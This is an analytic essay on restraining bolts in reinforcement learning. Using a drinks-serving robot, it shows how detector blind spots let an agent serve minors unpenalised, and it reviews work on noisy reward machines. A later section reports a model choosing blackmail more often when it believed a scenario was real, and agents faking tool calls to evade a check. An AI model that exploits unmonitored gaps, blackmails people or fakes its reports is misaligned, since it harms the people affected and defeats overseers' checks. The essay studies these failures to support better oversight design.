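Suppose a minor asks for wine. The robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering it and 0 for declining. A normative restraining bolt with the breach formula ◇(alcohol ∧ minor) subtracts 5 from the reward whenever the detector reports that the robot has served alcohol to a minor. The robot's own sensors give it enough information to treat minors and adults differently, for instance by where they sit. If the detector is correct, serving the wine has a net reward of −4, so the optimal policy is to decline.

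If the detector misses a share m of these violations at random, the average net reward for serving is

1 − 5(1 − m)

which is positive once m exceeds 0.8.

| Miss rate m | Average charge per violation | Average net reward | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | above 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | above 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | above 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.5 | above 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | +0.95 | above 100 |

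If its misses are random, the detector can therefore miss almost four in five violations before the optimal policy changes, and a larger penalty makes up for an even worse detector.

Random misses do make learning less stable. With a learning rate of 0.5, a detected violation always pushes the estimate for serving below zero, so the greedy policy is to decline. But three undetected servings in a row, which exploration will eventually produce, raise even the lowest possible estimate from −4 to −1.5, then −0.25 and then 0.375. The robot then serves wine to minors until the detector next reports a violation, which takes two servings on average at a miss rate of 50%. A learning rate that shrinks over time, as the convergence theorem requires, averages out such runs of misses.

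### Blind spots and further training

Suppose 1,000 minors ask for wine, 900 of them at well-lit tables and 100 at a dim corner table. One detector misses 10% of violations everywhere. Another catches every violation at the well-lit tables and none at the corner table. Both miss 10% overall, so they would get the same score on a test that measured only the average miss rate.

Under the first detector, the average penalty is 4.5 at every table, so the optimal policy always declines. Under the second, serving a minor at the corner table earns a reward of 1 and is never penalized, so the optimal policy serves all 100 of them, and the log shows no violations. Increasing the penalty does not help, because the bolt never applies it there.

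The robot can exploit the blind spot without knowing anything about cameras or lighting, as long as it has a feature that distinguishes the corner table from the others, such as its own position. The same would happen with a face classifier that mistook tall sixteen-year-olds for adults, if the robot could measure height. A robot with coarser features would be safer. If it could only distinguish the front of the room from the back, and a third of the minors at the back sat at the corner table, the miss rate at the back would be 33%, well below the 80% at which serving becomes worthwhile. Giving an agent better sensors can therefore increase its violations if the bolt's sensors stay the same.

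More training makes this worse. Q-learning's convergence theorem still applies, but to the rewards the bolt actually gives, so the robot approaches the best policy for the recorded rule. That rule forbids serving alcohol to anyone the detector reports as a minor.

Suppose the robot first trained in a simulator with correct labels, so its estimate for serving a minor is −4 at every table. It then keeps learning at real parties with the second detector, a learning rate of 0.5 and ε = 0.1. Because it has two actions, it serves a minor at random on one request in 20. Three such servings at the corner table, which take about 60 requests on average, raise the estimate there above zero, and serving becomes the greedy choice.

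| Per 1,000 requests from minors | True violations | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival from the simulator | 50 | 45 |
| After further training | 140 | 45 |

The 45 recorded violations are random servings at the well-lit tables, and their number doesn't change. True violations nearly triple because the robot now serves 95 of the 100 minors at the corner table instead of 5. If the designer then turns exploration off, recorded violations fall to zero, but 100 true violations remain.

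### False alarms

A detector can also report an adult as a minor. If it does so at rate f, serving wine to an adult has an average net reward of 1 − 5f, and the robot stops serving adults once f exceeds 0.2. Refusing adults breaks no rule about alcohol, but the robot no longer does its job.

False alarms limit how far a designer can raise the penalty to make up for misses. For the robot to decline minors and still serve adults, the penalty r has to satisfy

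1 / (1 − m) < r < 1 / f

A penalty can meet both conditions only if m + f is below 1, so the detector must report real minors at a higher rate than it wrongly reports adults.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 to 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 to 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 to 20 |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | none |

False alarms can be systematic too. If the detector always mistakes adults from one group for minors, the robot learns to refuse wine to that group. Only a penalty below 1 would prevent this, and a penalty that small would not deter any violations. False alarms also distort the log. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a robot that serves 9,000 adults and no minors would record 450 violations, while the robot with the blind corner records none.

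The earlier limit on violations for an agent whose return is within e of the optimum can take detector errors into account. Let π₀ again be a policy that never breaks the rule, and G the most task reward that any policy can gain over it. Let m be the highest miss rate in any situation, and F the expected discounted number of false alarms under π₀. The bolt records at least a share 1 − m of the violations V(π) that policy π commits, and it charges π₀ only for false alarms. Comparing the two returns gives

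V(π) ≤ [ (e + G)/r + F ] / (1 − m)

At the merchant's fork, a penalty of 300 limited violations to 0.096 per trip. If the detector misses half of all entries into danger, the limit doubles to 0.19, and adding 0.05 false alarms per lawful trip raises it to 0.29. The formula must use the highest miss rate, not the average, because the agent's choices determine which situations occur. If the detector misses every entry into danger at even one place, the limit becomes infinite.

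### Errors that stay in the automaton

The formula also assumes that an error affects only the step on which it happens. This is true of the alcohol rule, which concerns a single moment, but the other half of the party rule, exactly one drink and one snack for every guest, depends on what each guest has already received. If the detector misses a delivery, the automaton still records that the guest has had no drink, the robot returns with another, and nothing that happens later corrects the record.

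Even a small error rate then makes the automaton unreliable. If each step has a 1% chance of putting it in a wrong state from which it never recovers, the chance that it is still in the correct state after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Steps | Chance of a correct state, 1% error per step | Error rate per step that keeps this chance at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.051% |
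| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0051% |

Recovery makes a large difference. If an automaton in a wrong state had a 10% chance per step of returning to the right one, it would be correct about 91% of the time in the long run. The merchant's automaton can recover at the market, because a visit there puts it in *free* whatever happened before. Until then, one wrong fact can leave it in the wrong state for many steps. If the detector misses the ore, the automaton stays in *free*, and the merchant can cross any number of danger cells without a penalty, even if the detector reports each of them correctly. If it misses the market, the automaton stays in *bound*, and the bolt then penalises the merchant for entering danger lawfully.

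Freezing the policy after training does not protect against these errors, because the policy still uses the automaton's state to choose its actions. A robot that never broke the party rule in the simulator could still serve someone twice at the real party.

### Estimating the automaton's state

An agent that knows its detector is unreliable could estimate the automaton's state. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, compare several ways of doing this. They treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state, including the reward machine's true state, is hidden from the agent.

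The simplest method treats the most likely facts at each step as certain and advances the machine accordingly. The 2022 paper calls this thresholding and the 2024 paper calls it naive. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for every machine state and revises it after each observation, assuming that the detector's errors on different steps are independent. The third method trains a recurrent neural network, which can use the whole history, to predict the machine's state directly.

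In a gold-mining task, the agent must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as an independent chance of finding gold, its estimated chance of having gold rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The true chance stays at 30%, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. A drinks robot would make the same mistake if it served ten glasses to a guest with a 30% chance of being a minor. It would put the chance of a breach at 97%, but the true chance would still be 30% because all ten glasses went to the same person.

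The other tasks are harder because the agent cannot see everything that matters. In one, it drives through a junction with a traffic light to collect a package and return home, and it receives a delayed penalty if it crosses on red. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction. In another, a cleaning robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one in three chance of being done already, but the robot can check only by going into the kitchen.

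| Method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| most likely facts | digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | reverses through the junction, even on red | does the chores |
| independent updating | digs repeatedly in the same cell | waits for green | stays outside the kitchen |
| predicting the machine's state | digs in several cells | waits for green | performs about as well as with the true state |

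(In the gold mine, the last method is a hand-written rule that counts only the first dig in each cell.)

The traffic light is the closest of these tasks to a restraining bolt, and the naive agent breaks the rule there. The light is red less than half the time, so the agent always takes "not red" as the most likely fact, and its estimate of the machine's state never includes a violation when it reverses. In the kitchen, the same method succeeds partly by luck. The robot assumes that every chore still needs doing, which is wrong for a third of them but leads it to go in. Independent updating fails there because the estimated chance that a given chore has been done reaches 98% after ten steps outside, although the robot has learned nothing new.

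The 2024 experiments added a robot car that must touch a pillar of a named colour, one of 18 possible colours. All three methods learned effective policies. Li and colleagues think the car compensated for its poor estimates by driving closer to the pillars, where it was easier to tell what was true. An agent can therefore sometimes reduce detector errors through its own behaviour, just as the drinks robot can exploit them.

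Predicting the machine's state worked well on every task, with results over eight runs each close to those of an agent with access to the true state. A recurrent agent without the reward machine made little progress. But the prediction network needs correct examples. For each of the three larger tasks, the researchers trained it on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true facts and machine states. They warn that the method could lead to poor outcomes if some transitions are too rare to learn from. In a restraining bolt, violations are likely to be among those rare transitions.

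They also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, as the detector for the traffic-light task. It was nearly as effective as a model trained for that task. This somewhat supports the 2019 idea of using an off-the-shelf service, but naming the colour of a square in a simple picture is much easier than judging whether someone is 17 or 18.

The 2024 framework differs from the drinks robot mainly in that its agent receives the true rewards during training, even though it never sees the true facts. Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector then doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal, because the detector's output depends only on what the agent has already observed. A poor detector makes that behaviour harder to learn but doesn't make violations more rewarding. The drinks robot's detector also determines the penalties, so what it misses changes which behaviour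 is optimal. A designer could avoid this by training the robot with guests whose ages are on file, so that the penalties are correct even where the camera fails. Li and colleagues name training without true rewards as a direction for future work.

Parac and colleagues (2026) take on a harder problem, in which the agent also has to learn the reward machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, estimates how likely each event is from the sensor readings and searches for the machine that best fits the more certain histories. It learns a new machine when the current one probably does not explain a history the agent produces. Its agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than recurrent agents without a machine. In their basic model, however, the agent gets a direct signal from the environment showing whether an episode ended in success or failure. The drinks robot gets no such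 signal, because nobody at the party tells it afterwards that a guest was 16.

### Rewarding agents for not getting caught

The corner table is a small instance of a problem that Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. The paper covers alignment training, which uses rewards and penalties to make AI agents, such as language models, follow norms. It does not concern automata, but much of its argument can be tested on a restraining bolt.

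It begins with the claim that such training affects an agent only through the rewards it gives for scored episodes. A reward can represent a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain outweighs, and training applies the penalty only to violations it detects. It therefore penalizes neither an agent that always complies nor one that complies only where training would detect a violation. But training also rewards agents for finishing tasks, and when only an undetected violation would finish the task, the second agent earns more reward. Once deployed, agents work mostly where nobody scores them, can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation, and can sometimes influence whether anyone does.

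Baum and colleagues conclude that training favours agents that fail to follow norms in the situations where they will mostly work. They want designers to make the forbidden action unavailable when no gain should justify breaking a norm, such as keeping a confidence.

They cite an experiment in which the language model Claude Opus 4 could pursue its goals in a simulated company through blackmail. It used blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it had concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it had concluded it was a test. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, and cite another study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of this general kind. Their claim is about which agents training favours, so it doesn't predict that every trained model will behave this way.

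A restraining bolt acts only through reward, and the agent can weigh its penalties against other rewards, so this part of the argument applies almost by definition. The agent also sees the automaton's state, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because the state has no effect on the merchant's choices until penalties make "east" worth less in *bound* than in *free*. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about the written principles that developers give to language models, saying that the text is an input and reward determines what the model does with it.

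The claim that some gain will always outweigh the penalty is easier to dispute. Baum and colleagues have in mind agents that face higher stakes in use than any they faced in training. The drinks robot gets a reward of 1 per delivery wherever it works, and in a closed task like this the designer can set the penalty above the largest possible gain.

Whether the robot can comply selectively depends on the kind of error. If the detector misses violations at random, the robot cannot tell in advance which ones it will miss, so it cannot limit its violations to those. Baum and colleagues accept that random audits make detection harder to predict, but reply that the norm then remains an expected penalty that a larger gain could outweigh. For the drinks robot, no larger gain exists. If the detector has a blind spot, however, the argument applies fully. A policy of serving minors only at the corner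 table incurs no more penalty than one of never serving them, and it earns 100 more over the season.

This advantage exists only if the robot earns reward at the corner table during training. Baum and colleagues distinguish behaviour that is scored without the violation being detected from behaviour that isn't scored at all. In the second case, training favours neither policy, so the result depends on how the agent generalises. A network that had learned to refuse minors at every other table might well refuse them at the corner too. A designer who knows where the detector fails could therefore withhold the delivery reward there, or leave that location out of training.

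The designer can also change what the robot earns for obeying. Baum and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for stopping and handing a decision back when they have no legitimate way to proceed, but expect this only to make violations rarer. For the drinks robot, such a reward could completely remove the incentive to break the rule. If calling the host earned 1.1 and serving wine earned 1, the robot would do better to call the host at every table, whether or not the detector worked.

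The premise that agents can influence whether anyone notices them applies only partly to the robot, which has no action that switches off the camera. But if it could leave a glass for a minor to collect at the corner table, two steps away, the delivery would still be worth 0.81 with γ = 0.9, and Q-learning could discover this by trial and error. A tabular Q-learner cannot react to a check that does not exist, because only rewards and penalties it has received affect its estimates, but more capable agents can. When OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them faked tool calls. According to Baum and colleagues, these agents expected a check of their transcripts that had apparently never been implemented.

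The argument about evidence is also weaker for the robot. Baum and colleagues say that no test of behaviour can show how an agent acts unobserved, since a capable agent may recognise the test. A drinks robot cannot recognise an audit done after the party, when the host compares the serving log with the guests' documents. If one in ten requests from minors comes from the corner table, checking 29 randomly chosen requests from minors gives a 95% chance of including at least one from that table. For a blind spot that covers 1% of these requests, the host would need to check 299. The audit stays independent of the robot's training as long as its results do not feed into the reward.

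Making violations unavailable depends on the same detector, because a program that stops wine from reaching minors also has to identify them. Suppose the robot loses no reward when an attempt is blocked, so it tries to serve everyone who asks. The table compares this robot with a fully trained one under a penalty of 5, for 1,000 requests from minors.

| Detector | True violations with a penalty | True violations with a block |
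|---|---|---|
| misses 10% at random | 0 | 100 |
| misses everything at the corner table | 100 | 100 |

The penalty does better against random misses because the robot learns not to try, whereas the block lets through every attempt that the detector misses. Neither helps at the corner table. Baum and colleagues concede that a guard that has to interpret what it observes can only approximate a guarantee, and they recommend that it pass uncertain cases to a human. At the party, the robot would refuse wine to anyone the detector cannot clearly identify as an adult, which would replace some misses with false alarms. The robot could still serve a minor whom the detector confidently takes for an adult. To rule that out, the host would have to keep alcohol off the robot's tray and have a person serve it.
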